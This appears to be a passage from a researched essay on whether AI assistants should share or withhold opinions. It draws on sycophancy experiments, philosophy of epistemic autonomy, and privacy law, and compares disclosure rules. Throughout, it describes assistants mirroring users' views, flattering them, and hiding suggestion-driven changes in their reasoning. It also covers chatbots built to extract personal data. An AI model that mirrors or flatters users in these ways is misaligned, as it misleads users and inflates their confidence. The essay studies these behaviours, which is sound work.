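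Ryu, Kim and colleagues tested a form of this in *Feeling Right vs. Being Right* (2026). They asked 31 adults in South Korea, aged 20 to 41, to discuss three moral dilemmas with GPT-4o. In one, a friend confesses to a hit-and-run, and an innocent man then goes on trial for it. In another, the participant sees a friend's fiancé checking into a hotel with another woman three months before the wedding. In the third, the participant must choose between rescuing a homeless sibling and keeping the money saved for their own marriage. For each dilemma, participants made a choice, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 and began the conversation by telling the model their choice and their reasons.

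Each participant saw three styles of reply, one per dilemma. The researchers based two of them on Goffman's idea of face. In active sycophancy, the model satisfies the user's wish for approval by praising their choice and criticising the alternative. In passive sycophancy, it respects the user's wish for independence by withholding disagreement and stressing that the decision is theirs. In the neutral style, it sets out the advantages and disadvantages of both options and asks challenging questions.

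| Style | Rise in confidence | Open-mindedness (1–7) | Seemed supportive (1–7) | Seemed to avoid judgement (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active sycophancy | +9.0 | 4.09 | 6.42 | 3.07 |
| Passive sycophancy | +8.4 | 4.29 | 5.07 | 4.36 |
| Neutral | +4.7 | 5.18 | 3.87 | 3.26 |

The open-mindedness column shows one of three sets of questions, which measured how far participants avoided dogmatism. The other two gave similar results. Participants changed their choice in only three of 93 conversations (3.2%), but withholding disagreement raised their confidence almost as much as outright praise did. Ryu and colleagues found no significant difference in open-mindedness between the two sycophantic styles.

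In interviews, most participants found the passive style insincere. One complained that it amounted to being told the choice was theirs. But some took the lack of objection as approval, and one felt relaxed enough to go ahead with the decision. In Cheng and colleagues' work on personal conflicts, people also often took neutral replies as approval.

The study's warning applies to only one way of being reticent, because the neutral style also withheld a verdict. The instructions for that style were to analyse both options and, where necessary, present the case for the one the participant had rejected. The supporter and the opponent would get something close to that from an assistant that withheld its opinions from everyone, if it did this well. None of the three styles gave participants an honest opinion of the model's own, so the experiment can't show whether a fair analysis works better with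 or without a verdict.

The passive style also did more than withhold opinions. One sample reply tells the user that "whatever you choose is valid". This endorses the user's choice, which is odd when that choice lets an innocent man go to prison. Reassurance like this may explain some of the rise in confidence. Participants might also have become surer just by explaining their choice, even without a reply, but the study had no group that did so without the AI.

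The open-mindedness scores partly describe the conversation instead of the participant's thinking. Participants rated statements such as "In this conversation, I was able to learn from challenging questions", and only the neutral style was designed to include such questions. The experiment used imaginary dilemmas and had 31 participants, all used to AI, so it can't show how large the effect would be for people making a real decision.

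Models sometimes withhold their opinions without being told to. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-5 declined to judge some users' opinions but did judge a stranger's. A developer that made its model withhold opinions from everyone would at least remove this difference, because the model wouldn't judge the stranger's opinion either, but the model would also withhold honest criticism.

An assistant that withholds its opinions can reduce the risk that users mistake its silence for approval if it explains the silence and still challenges them. It might tell someone who opposes a street closure, "I don't give anyone my view on this, so please don't take my silence as agreement. The strongest argument against your position is that the shops on closed streets elsewhere did better." It should give a supporter an equally strong argument from the other side. The assistant then gives neither user a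 verdict, but it still uses what each of them disclosed to decide which objection to raise first.

Such an explanation doesn't justify withholding an answer to a factual question. If a user is sure that antibiotics will cure a cold, an assistant that discusses both sides and leaves the decision to them has failed to tell them that antibiotics don't work on colds. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec classes it as lying by omission to deliberately withhold information that would materially change a user's understanding.

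But users may not welcome the challenge. Ryu and colleagues found that participants who were unsure preferred the neutral style because it helped them think, while those who had already made up their minds wanted validation. If developers decide how much an assistant challenges people based on user satisfaction, it will probably challenge those with the firmest convictions least.

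## What user autonomy requires

When a user wants validation, an assistant can give it, or it can go against the user's wishes and challenge them, which gives them more to reason with. A designer could claim that either choice protects the user's autonomy.

Epistemic autonomy is a person's ability to form and revise beliefs through their own reasoning, including reasoned reliance on others. The term is used for four different things, and they favour different rules for an assistant.

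### Four senses of autonomy

Independence means forming a view before hearing anyone else's. Responsiveness to reasons means having the evidence and arguments, including unwelcome ones, and being able to change one's mind because of them. Control means deciding whether and when to hear an opinion. Freedom from manipulation means nobody changes one's mind by bypassing one's reasoning.

| What the assistant should do for | City centre | Doctorate | Cold |
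|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Let the user form a view on closure before giving its own | Ask which way they lean, and why, before advising | Let the user guess whether antibiotics work before answering |
| Responsiveness to reasons | Present the best case for each side, including the one the user dislikes | Point out that their savings will run out in the third year | Explain that viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria |
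| Control | Give an opinion to a user who wants one, and just the letter to a user who wants only that | Give a straight answer if they ask for one | Answer the question, and go into detail only if they want it |
| Freedom from manipulation | Avoid slanting the facts or passing off the user's view as an independent judgement | Avoid flattering them into going or scaring them into staying | Avoid exaggerating the side effects of antibiotics, even to get a true belief across |

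A person can form a view independently without being responsive to reasons. For example, someone who came to oppose closing a street to cars after struggling to park there reached that view alone, but may never have heard the case for the closure. Another person may first learn of the question from an assistant's answer and still weigh both sides carefully.

Whether a user has stated an opinion is also a poor sign of whether they think independently. The supporter may be repeating a newspaper editorial, while the user who stated no opinion may have thought about closure for years.

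Users' control over what they hear includes the right not to know something yet. In an example from Askell and colleagues, a person with a difficult diagnosis wants to discuss it without hearing how likely a treatment is to work, and Claude may need to find out gently what they want to know. The user with a cold can likewise decline to discuss antibiotics, but can't reasonably expect the assistant to agree that they work, because this control doesn't extend to what is true.

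Askell and colleagues define manipulation as influencing people by illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency. Evidence, sound arguments and accurate appeals to emotion are legitimate. Mirroring a user's opinion is a borderline case, because a developer can cause it without meaning to influence anyone. But a user who mistakes their own repeated view for a second opinion becomes more confident for a bad reason, and the harm is the same whether or not anyone intended it.

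### The argument for withholding an opinion

People who think that independence requires an assistant to withhold its opinion could argue as follows:

1. To be autonomous on a question, a person must form their own view before relying on anyone else's.
2. Someone who hears an opinion first may form a different view from the one they would have formed alone.
3. A user who hasn't stated a view may not have formed one.
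4. An assistant shouldn't reduce a user's autonomy, even at the user's request.
5. So an assistant should withhold its opinion until the user has formed a view.

Experiments on anchoring support the second premise, at least for estimates and unfamiliar questions. The third is true, although an assistant could simply ask. The fourth is more doubtful, because a user who asks for an opinion is exercising control. Some people read film reviews before seeing the film and others wait until afterwards, and it would be odd for a newspaper to enforce either order to protect their autonomy.

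Even if all the premises are true, they support only a delay, because the argument gives the assistant no reason to stay quiet once the silent user has thought about closure. It therefore can't justify always withholding opinions. The argument also applies to friends and newspapers as much as to assistants, and to questions about colds as much as to questions about traffic. Hardly anyone thinks people lose their autonomy by asking a pharmacist about antibiotics before forming their own view, which suggests something is wrong with the first premise.

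### Relying on a better source

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski rejects that premise in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), which summarises a book-length argument that believing something on authority is compatible with autonomy and even follows from it. We can't check whether our senses and memory are reliable without using them, so we have to trust them. Other people have much the same faculties, so consistency commits us to some trust in theirs. And we can often see that someone else is more likely to be right than we are. A person who governs their own beliefs carefully will then believe what that other person believes.

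Zagzebski adapts this account, including the idea of pre-emption, from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. Pre-emption means that when someone treats a source as an authority, the source's belief replaces their own reasons on the question instead of being added to them. Suppose an assistant answers yes-or-no questions about cold remedies correctly 95% of the time and a user does so 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree 32% of the time. A user who always follows the assistant will be right 95% of the time, but one who sticks to their own answer in half of the disagreements will be right only 82.5% of the time.

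Zagzebski recounts Arnon Keren's objection that people who disagree with an expert can also suspend judgement, which at least avoids a false belief. She replies that the expert can suspend judgement too, and that people do best to follow the expert in this as well. So an assistant can be a good authority on whether a question is settled only if it is willing to say when the evidence doesn't settle it.

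*Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) objects that pre-emption looks least attractive when the user and the source already agree. Suppose the supporter has good reasons for closure, hears the assistant agree, and from then on supports closure because the assistant does. They have replaced reasons they understood with one they can't inspect, and if the assistant was mirroring them, that new reason is just their own opinion repeated back.

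In *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's book, Baril questions the step from trusting oneself to trusting others. Zagzebski defends self-trust partly by arguing that doubting our own faculties would leave us in conflict with ourselves. Baril compares this to trusting yourself because someone will give you a cupcake if you do, which gives you no reason to trust another person, however similar their faculties are to yours. Baril also suggests that working out moral and religious beliefs for oneself may be part of living well, at least for some people. Neither objection adds much support to the argument for withholding opinions about colds, because the evidence that doctors know more than patients about antibiotics doesn't depend on whether self-doubt causes inner conflict.

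### Whether an assistant can be an authority

According to some recent philosophical work on AI, an assistant isn't the kind of source people can responsibly rely on. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a condition called epistemia, in which fluent answers take the place of checking and people feel they understand something they couldn't justify. On this view, the problem is that a language model cannot form, hold or revise beliefs, not that users trust the wrong source.

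That claim seems too strong as a description of what models do. In the experiment by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, models changed their answers when a credible source contradicted them, which is at least a working substitute for revising a belief. Zagzebski's account doesn't require a source to have beliefs, since it allows a satellite navigation system to be an authority. The user needs good grounds for thinking the source more reliable than themselves. A driver finds out within the hour whether the directions were right, but nobody gets such a check on an assistant's judgement that quiet streets matter more than easy parking.

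*Position* (2026) argues that people who treat a chatbot as an oracle stop judging sources for themselves, which is a bigger loss than forgetting facts they could look up. Search engines return a list of competing sources, so people have to compare them and decide which to believe. A chatbot does the searching, comparing and summarising and returns a single answer. But an assistant can leave some of that judgment to users by naming its sources and saying where they disagree, even while giving an opinion.

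There is also evidence that people don't rely on assistants in the careful way that Zagzebski describes. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave people advice on everyday dilemmas between selfishness and generosity. Participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than AI ones but followed both equally. In a second study, some participants first saw the AI give irrelevant and inappropriate advice. They trusted it less than other participants did, yet its next recommendation influenced them about as much. Relying on an assistant in this way isn't an exercise of autonomy in Zagzebski's sense, because the person's judgement of the source doesn't affect whether they follow it.

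### Deferring on moral questions

Many philosophers think that deferring to someone is worse on a moral question than on a factual one. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, uses the example of someone wondering whether it is all right to eat meat. They can take a friend's word that animals suffer, but it seems odd for them to take the friend's word that eating meat is wrong without hearing any reasons. Similarly, in the question about the city centre, the user can rely on the assistant for how much traffic a closure would remove, but whether cleaner air justifies a longer walk for disabled residents is a moral question.

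Hills argues that people should make their own moral judgements because they should aim for moral understanding, which means grasping why something is right or wrong, and they can't usually get this from someone's bare word. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone said it was right does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right. Hills rejects some simpler explanations. If there were no moral knowledge to pass on, people should stop making moral judgements altogether, not make their own. Reliable moral advisers may be hard to find, but doubts about the reliability of moral judgement apply to one's own judgement too.

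McGrath (2023) thinks that moral deference can be appropriate and can provide knowledge, but finds two drawbacks. A person who defers can't give others the reasons for their view, though we generally expect people to have some. They also can't act for the reasons that make the action right.

McGrath adds that we have few independent ways to identify moral experts, so we tend to credit people with good moral judgement when they agree with us. An assistant that mirrored each user's views would therefore seem wise to everyone. The supporter and the opponent could each take its agreement as a sign of unusually sound judgement, and then defer to it on questions they had never considered.

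*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) argues that moral deference is no worse than other kinds of deference. People rely on moral advice all the time, and often should. In one of Sliwa's examples, a couple planning their wedding wonder whether it would be fair to ask the groom's parents to pay more than the bride's because they are richer. The couple know that their own interests may bias them, so they ask a friend. In another, a woman who can't always tell whether her emails are rude relies on a friend who is a better judge. The philosopher Karen Jones makes a similar point about Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. She thinks he should sometimes take women's word that something is sexist, even when he can't see their reasons.

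Sliwa has other explanations for the cases that do seem odd. A man who phones a friend to ask whether to ruin his suit by saving a drowning child is disturbing because he doesn't already know. Deferring to a friend about eating meat is unwise because the question is so controversial that the friend is unlikely to be reliable. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers a related explanation, that moral deference looks suspicious because it usually means deferring to someone no better placed to judge. Lewis (2020) replies that such explanations, even together, don't cover all the troubling cases.

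The two sides disagree less than they seem to. An earlier paper by Hills, which Sliwa quotes, calls it "unacceptable" for mature adults to refuse to think about moral questions for themselves. By 2013, Hills concluded more mildly that trusting a bare moral verdict is rarely ideal but sometimes right, for example when someone's own judgement is badly biased. On the other side, the blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) accepts that someone's word gives knowledge at best, not understanding, but denies that people would understand more by ignoring reliable advice.

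Sliwa's wedding example shows how users can get worse advice by disclosing their opinion. The couple want advice because they don't trust their own leaning. If they say they think it would be fair to ask for more, an assistant that mirrors users' opinions will present their own bias to them as impartial advice.

### Opinions with and without reasons

If Hills is right, an assistant that says only "Yes, close the centre" gives the user little of what they need, while one that explains its opinion gives them something to assess. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* supports this by distinguishing deferential testimony from cooperative testimony, which can be a source of moral understanding. Sliwa would accept a bare opinion when the assistant is reliable and the user isn't. But that rarely applies to a public controversy, so Sliwa too would see little use in an unexplained opinion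 on closing the centre. The two views differ more over the wedding or the rude email, where Sliwa would accept a simple yes or no from a good judge.

Giving people reasons doesn't ensure that they use them. In their third study, Landes and colleagues had an AI recommend the selfish option to 663 people in the UK. One dilemma was whether to sell an old laptop to an uncle for the agreed $200 or to a website for $300. Each participant got the recommendation with sensible reasons, a neutral restatement of the dilemma, or absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and resent a low price. The sensible reasons were no more persuasive than the neutral restatement, and the absurd ones moved people towards generosity. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to the recommendation as long as it seems good enough.

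That conclusion may be too pessimistic. The reason for taking $300 instead of $200 is obvious, so participants who received no reasons could easily work it out themselves. Reasons probably matter more when they contain something new, as they often did in the political experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues.

Landes and colleagues also argue that when people weigh the reasons for themselves, it makes no difference whether the model cares about truth, because a good reason is still good if it comes from a bad source. This holds for a purely moral consideration, such as the unfairness of breaking a promise to an uncle, but not for a factual claim such as "closure cut asthma attacks in three other cities", which the user has to check or take on trust.

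### Two users with the same belief

Suppose a city should close its centre to traffic, mainly because this would clean the air around a school and good buses could bring people in. Two residents ask the assistant for its opinion without stating their own. It favours closure and gives those reasons. The first resident reads only the opening line and believes it. The second reads on, worries about ambulances, works out that the city could exempt them, and then agrees. Both now hold the same true belief, and their votes will count equally.

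If the assistant is reliable, the copier may even know that the city should close its centre, but they lack the abilities that Hills says make up moral understanding. Someone who understands why closure is right can follow an explanation of it, put it in their own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and give the reasons for the conclusion. They can also do this in similar new cases. If the council next proposes to close a bridge that no bus crosses, the reasoner will notice that part of the case for closure is missing, while the copier will have to ask again. The copier also can't defend the view to a neighbour who disagrees, and won't know to reconsider it if the city cuts its buses.

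A person who copies the answer about antibiotics has a similar gap in understanding. They may ask for antibiotics for flu next winter because they never learned that antibiotics don't work on viruses. But they can ask about flu then, and nobody expects them to defend their view to the neighbours.

The reasoner had the abilities that autonomy requires without stating any view, and stating one first might not have helped the copier. If the copier had typed "I think it should" on a hunch, the assistant's agreement would have made them more confident without giving them any of the abilities they lacked, and might have made them even less likely to read its reasons. If they had typed "I think it shouldn't", the disagreement might have made them curious enough to read on, or they might have switched sides and still been copying.

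Thinking first can help. It did for people who had thirty minutes in Zhi, Kumar and Lee's essay experiment, but they spent the time reading documents and building arguments, which isn't much like typing a one-line opinion. Hills compares understanding to a skill that people acquire by practice, and they can practice after hearing the assistant's opinion as well as before. After giving its reasons, the assistant could ask the copier whether they would also close the bridge.

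### Standards for comparing the rules

Each of the four senses of autonomy gives a standard for judging a rule. Accuracy is a fifth standard, which matters whenever a question has a right answer. It isn't part of autonomy, since people can reason freely and still end up wrong.

1. **Independence:** Can users form a view before they hear the assistant's?
2. **Reasons:** Do users get the strongest evidence and arguments, including those against a view they have stated, in a form they can assess and apply?
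3. **Control:** Can users get an opinion when they want one and avoid it when they don't?
4. **Freedom from manipulation:** Can users tell whose judgement they are hearing, and whether it already takes their own view into account?
5. **Accuracy:** Do users end up with true beliefs?

When users who haven't stated a view ask for an opinion straight away, their control over the conversation conflicts with their independence in forming a view. Control should usually take priority, because independence mainly protects the person who is giving it up. Users can't waive freedom from manipulation in the same way, since nobody can agree to an influence they don't know about. Freedom from manipulation therefore works better as a limit on every rule than as something to trade against control or independence. For example, an assistant shouldn't use a scare story about antibiotics, even if it would spread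 the truth faster than an explanation.

A user's need to think independently can also conflict with their need for reasons. If the assistant sets out the arguments before the user has thought about the question, those arguments may anchor the user as much as an opinion would, but without them the user may have fewer reasons to consider.

Giving users relevant reasons conflicts with leaving them in control when the opponent asks only for a letter to the council and the assistant knows of a serious objection to it. The case for speaking up is stronger if the user's choice affects other people, as when someone with a cold is about to ask for antibiotics, since overuse breeds resistant bacteria. With the letter, the assistant could ask whether the opponent wants to hear an objection. That leaves the choice with the opponent, but it also reveals that the assistant has an objection.

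## The conditional rules compared

The user-first, unstated-only and error-only rules all make the assistant's willingness to give an opinion depend on what the user has said, so even its silence can be informative. Each rule suits at least one kind of question but fails some of the people who most need an opinion. A designer can get most of the benefits by having the assistant give every user the same opinion and vary only the timing and delivery.

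### User-first

User-first works best for the doctorate. The assistant asks which way the user is leaning and why, and the user's answer improves the advice because it includes things only the user knows. The delay does little harm, since the decision is rarely urgent.

The rule helps less in the city centre case. In Zhi, Kumar and Lee's essay experiment, thinking alone first helped only when people had enough time, and an assistant can't tell how much time a silent user has. The rule also requires users to state a view but not to think about it first. A user can type "I suppose so" and get the assistant's opinion without having done any independent thinking, and the assistant then has a view to mirror. Small models agree with beginners about as readily as with professors, so a careless guess may sway the answer as much as a considered opinion would.

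The rule makes little sense for factual questions. Someone in a pharmacy queue who asks whether antibiotics shorten a cold just wants to know, though a teacher might ask a class to guess first.

A designer could fix some of this by exempting factual questions and by hiding the user's view from the model until it has formed an opinion, for example by rewriting the user's statements as questions. That would reduce mirroring, but users would still have to reveal what they think.

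### Views as the price of an opinion

Under user-first, people have to say what they think about a car ban, an abortion law or their own diagnosis before they can hear what the assistant thinks. *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data*, part of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), prohibits organisations from processing data that reveals a person's political opinions, or data about their health, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. A company could still adopt the rule, but it would have to decide whether answering "What do you think?" counts as explicit consent.

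Guessing a user's politics instead of asking wouldn't avoid the problem. *Special category data*, guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, advises political campaigners that in most circumstances they need explicit consent to target people using such data, "inferred or otherwise". The guidance gives a guess about someone's politics the same protection as a statement, although an assistant answering a question isn't running a campaign.

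The assistant may also keep the user's view long after the conversation ends. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about people who donated their data. The users had explicitly asked for only 4% of them. About 7% contained information in the GDPR's specially protected categories, most often about health, and 54% of participants had at least one such memory. OpenAI's policy was not to save sensitive information unless the user asked. The percentages are approximate, because GPT-4o sorted the memories and agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time.

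An ordinary follow-up question can lead a user to put a political view into an assistant's memory. For *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers tried to get ChatGPT to remember the politics of invented users. Repeating a statement up to ten times didn't work. They had more success answering the questions ChatGPT asked in its replies. After eight prompts, it saved a note that one user supported education about abortion access. Its last question before that was about the best place to share such information. Under user-first, the assistant would routinely ask for people's views.

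People tell machines about themselves, but they often expect something in return. *Intimate Exchanges* (Moon, 2000) found that reciprocity and the sequence of the exchange affected whether people revealed intimate information to a computer. Later chatbot research, reviewed in *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026), found that users disclosed more after the chatbot did, though the benefits depended on whether its disclosure seemed relevant and appropriate. But in *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026), people rated a robot that talked more about itself as a less effective teammate. One participant, who wanted the robot to share first, felt it was trying to "trick me into talking".

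Under the user-first rule, the assistant asks for the user's view before offering anything itself. Someone who would happily discuss the car ban after hearing the assistant's opinion may resent having to go first. But if the assistant went first to make people more forthcoming, its opinion would anchor theirs.

A chatbot can also ask so pleasantly that people don't notice how much they are revealing. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots with different instructions. Those that asked bluntly for personal information got the most, but made people uncomfortable and drew more false answers. Another chatbot offered empathy, reassurance and short stories about other people's experiences. It got less information than the blunt ones but significantly more than an ordinary chatbot,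 and nobody who used it reported discomfort. This suggests that a lack of complaints would be poor evidence that users were content to reveal their views, although the information in the experiment was mostly facts such as age, hobbies and country, and people might not reveal their politics as easily.

### Inviting a view without requiring one

The assistant could instead invite the user's view: "I can tell you what I think now, or you can tell me your view first. It's fine if you don't have one." People in a hurry could get an answer immediately, and those who wanted to keep their politics private could do so. The assistant could add that hearing its opinion first might influence the user's, so the user would know why the order might matter.

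Some people who would benefit from thinking first would skip it, and how many would depend on how the assistant asked. Zhan and colleagues also tried a form, shown before the conversation, that offered a more personalised chat in return for personal details. Only 24% of people shared any, but more than 90% revealed something when the chatbots asked during the conversation. A designer who wants the invitation to be a real choice should therefore make it as easy to ignore as the form was.

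The invitation is better than the requirement in all three examples. The would-be doctoral student will probably accept it, because their own leaning matters. The silent user in the city can decide whether they have time. In the cold example, the assistant can skip the invitation and answer.

### Unstated-only

The unstated-only rule makes most sense for a public question when the developer knows its model mirrors users' opinions and hasn't been able to fix this. If the silent user asks about the city centre in a new conversation with memory off, the assistant has little to mirror. The supporter and the opponent get the arguments without the assistant's opinion, which at least spares them false agreement.

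But a user who hasn't stated a view is also the one most likely to be anchored by a first answer, so the assistant gives its opinion to the person it can influence most easily. It withholds that opinion from users already convinced of the opposite view, who could hear it with much less risk of simply adopting it.

The rule does worse on personal decisions. Someone who wants advice on whether to do a doctorate has to hide which way they are leaning, or the assistant won't give it. If they say they badly want to do one, they have given the assistant the most useful fact it could have, but it must then decline to say whether they should.

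Under this rule, a user who is sure that antibiotics work for a cold gets no verdict, though they need one more than a user who only asked. The assistant could still explain how antibiotics work, but that would reveal the answer. On factual questions, an assistant following this rule must therefore either leave out the decisive fact or effectively give its opinion.

Even on public questions, the rule relies on the assistant not knowing what silent users think. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o and a small Llama model could tell Republicans from Democrats by their posts on Debate.org and Reddit. On the F1 scale, where guessing scores about 0.5 and a perfect record scores 1, GPT-4o scored 0.80 on Reddit comments about subjects other than politics and 0.69 on Debate.org. Posts about religion and economics revealed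 more about users' politics than posts about sport or music, though words such as "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift" were also political signals.

Ordinary users' politics would probably be harder to infer, because the Reddit sample came from popular commenters in two partisan forums. A person's party also doesn't determine what they think about a car ban. But an assistant with memory can have far more information about someone than the hundred or so recent comments collected for each Reddit user.

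If the rule counts such inferences as disclosure, the assistant will stop giving opinions to many of its regular users. If it counts only stated views, the assistant can mirror a view it has inferred. A designer could set a confidence threshold for counting inferences, since GPT-4o did little better than chance on posts where it reported the least confidence and scored above 0.8 where it reported the most. A better fix is to have the assistant form its opinion in a separate step, without access to memory or the user's stated view. But an assistant that can do this has no reason to withhold its opinion from the supporter or the opponent, so the rule becomes open sharing.

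### Error-only

The best case for error-only is someone who is sure that antibiotics will shorten their cold and is about to ask a doctor for some. They didn't ask whether they were right, but they would probably want to know, and other people are better off if they don't take antibiotics needlessly.

The rule relies on the assistant's own idea of what counts as an error, and even a good assistant is less reliable when it disagrees with the user than it is overall. Suppose the assistant and the user each answer yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are independent. The assistant is right in a disagreement only when the user is wrong:

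share of disagreements where the assistant is right = a(1 − u) ÷ [a(1 − u) + u(1 − a)]

Here a is how often the assistant is right and u is how often the user is.

| Assistant right overall | User right overall | How often they disagree | Assistant right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 70% | 30% | 98% |
| 90% | 70% | 34% | 79% |
| 90% | 80% | 26% | 69% |
| 90% | 90% | 18% | 50% |
| 90% | 95% | 14% | 32% |

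The first row might describe questions about common medicines, where the assistant should speak up. The last row might describe questions about people's own finances or what is on their television, where an assistant that is right 90% of the time would still be wrong in about two-thirds of its corrections. The assistant should therefore compare its reliability with the user's on the subject being discussed.

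An opponent of closing the city centre to cars may care more about car access than quiet streets. If the assistant treats this preference as a mistake, it will argue with opponents and leave supporters alone. In the earlier example of a supporter at 80 and an opponent at 20, their average rose to 52 when both heard the assistant's view. Telling only the opponent would raise it to 52.5. The difference is small, but the supporter would also not hear that the assistant is less keen on closure than they are.

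In the doctorate example, the assistant can correct a belief about the number of lectureships but can't sensibly call the user's longing an error.

A designer could limit the rule to factual claims where the evidence is strong and a mistake would do real harm. The assistant would correct the belief about antibiotics but help with the letter to the council, perhaps after asking whether the opponent wants to hear objections. It would also need to answer when people ask for its opinion, since otherwise those who are right could never find out that they are.

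### What silence tells the user

A user who knows which rule the assistant follows can sometimes work out its opinion when it doesn't give one.

| Rule | When the assistant gives no opinion | What the user can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Open sharing | Only when the user hasn't asked | Nothing about its opinion |
| Uniform reticence | On every question in the class | Nothing about its opinion |
| User-first | Until the user states a view | Nothing about its opinion |
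| Unstated-only | Once the user has disclosed a view | That the assistant thinks it knows their view |
| Error-only | Unless the user states a view it thinks mistaken | After stating a view, that the assistant probably sees no mistake |

Under unstated-only, people can learn something about their profile from the assistant's silence. If someone asks a neutral question about the city centre and the assistant declines to answer, they can conclude that it has guessed their view from earlier conversations. They still don't know what it guessed or whether the guess was right.

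Under the error-only rule, silence can be strong evidence that a claim is true. Suppose a user is 70% sure of a factual claim, and the assistant objects to 90% of false claims and 5% of true ones. It stays silent on 95% of true claims and 10% of false ones, so its silence has a likelihood ratio of 9.5. That raises the user's odds from 2.3 to about 22, and they can reasonably be 96% sure. But if the assistant mirrors users and objects to only 30% of false claims, the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4, and they should be only 76% sure. A user who doesn't know about the mirroring will still be 96% sure, so the assistant will have misled them even though it never said it agreed.

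Silence may also mean that the assistant has no opinion or didn't notice the claim. An assistant could reduce the confusion by saying "I haven't checked the figures in your letter", but it would have to say this often.

Most people won't know the rule, so they will interpret silence as they would in conversation. In the study by Ryu and colleagues, some participants took a lack of objection as approval. Explaining the rule helps under uniform reticence, because users learn that the silence doesn't depend on them. Under the error-only rule, the explanation makes silence seem more like agreement.

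Users who know the rule can easily get round it. Under user-first, they can make up a view. Under unstated-only, they can start a new conversation with memory off. Under error-only, they can claim first that the city should close its centre and then that it shouldn't, and see which one the assistant objects to. Withholding an opinion under these rules therefore mainly affects users who don't know them.

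### An assistant that sometimes gives no advice

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2026 experiment on how people treat advice from an AI that doesn't always give it. The 455 participants each made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card. For each decision, they picked an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their minds. One group was told that the AI would advise on every decision, and the other that it would advise when it judged its input to be beneficial.

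In the second group, the message "No advice available" replaced the advice on two of the eight decisions. The researchers chose these two at random, so whether advice appeared did not depend on the participant's answer. On the last two decisions, the AI advised everyone, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the option it recommended.

| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes gave no advice |
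|---|---|---|
| Rated their own financial skill highly (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The fall among everyone else was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two groups' responses was. The AI's occasional silence seems to have kept confident people from losing interest. Among those whose first answers were wrong, acceptance fell from 56.7% to 41.4% during the session when the AI always gave advice, but rose from 60.6% to 67.2% when it sometimes didn't.

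Confident participants also reported less mental effort when the AI was sometimes silent, and the researchers think this explains the effect. However, they estimate that the reduced effort accounted for an increase of only about 2.3 percentage points. They found no sign that occasional silence made people more confident in the AI's advice.

The convinced opponent resembles the participants who rated themselves highly. Such people might listen more to an assistant's objections if it doesn't comment on everything, which is a point in favour of a narrow error-only rule. The results don't support withholding opinions from people who feel unsure, as the user-first rule does until they state a view.

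But the experiment didn't test any of the conditional rules. Its silences were random, whereas under those rules they would depend on what the user had said. Participants could also have misread the silences. Someone who has just chosen an option and believes the AI speaks when it has something useful to add might take "No advice available" to mean that their choice was fine. The decisions were hypothetical, the session lasted about 15 minutes, and the researchers had carefully tested their explanation of the AI's policy. They warn that people may take unexplained silence as a sign of failure or incompetence.

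### The same opinion at a different time

Much of the benefit of the conditional rules comes from timing. User-first gives people time to think, and unstated-only keeps the user's view from influencing the assistant's judgement. An assistant can provide both benefits and still give everyone the same opinion.

An assistant can first form a judgement from the question and the facts alone, and only then consider whether the user's view adds any evidence. Comparing a model's answers before and after it sees the user's view is a better check for influence than asking the model whether the user influenced it. Yao and colleagues describe research from 2023 in which suggesting a wrong answer lowered models' accuracy on hard reasoning tasks by as much as 36 percentage points. The models justified the suggested answer in their written reasoning without acknowledging the suggestion.

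Users can make this comparison themselves. On The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, Staiman and Zhou advise researchers to ask their question before revealing which answer they favour, then reveal it and ask whether, and why, the analysis changes. They also suggest repeating the question in a temporary chat without memory to see whether the sources and conclusions differ or only the tone.

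The assistant can also put its reasons before its conclusion. A resident who reads only the opening line will then see a reason instead of a conclusion. This should help with the questions about the city centre and the doctorate, where people need to weigh things for themselves. But it won't make anyone read carefully, and reasons can anchor people too. For the question about the cold, the assistant should put "no" first, because a person skimming on the way to the doctor might otherwise miss it.

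Some people will want the assistant's opinion right away and others will want it later or not at all, so the assistant can let them choose. It might set out the case for and against closure and finish with "I do have a view, if you'd like it." An app could hide the opinion behind a button. If the assistant remembers anything from the exchange, it can be that the user likes to hear opinions last, which is much less sensitive than their view of the car ban. The offer reveals that the assistant has an opinion, but if everyone gets the same offer, it doesn't reveal which side the assistant takes.

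Finally, the assistant can say what would change its mind. It could tell both the supporter and the opponent, "I lean towards closing the centre, but I'd reconsider if ambulances had no other way to reach the hospital." The opponent then knows that a fact about ambulances could change the assistant's view, but that repeating their conviction won't. This also makes mirroring easier to spot, because the user has reason to be suspicious if the assistant later changes sides without being given a new fact. With the doctorate, it might say that a funded place would change its advice.

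The assistant can also vary its delivery, as long as it expresses the same confidence to everyone. It can acknowledge the opponent's worry about parking before disagreeing, and be brisker with someone who asked for a one-line answer.

### Training a model to keep its opinion fixed

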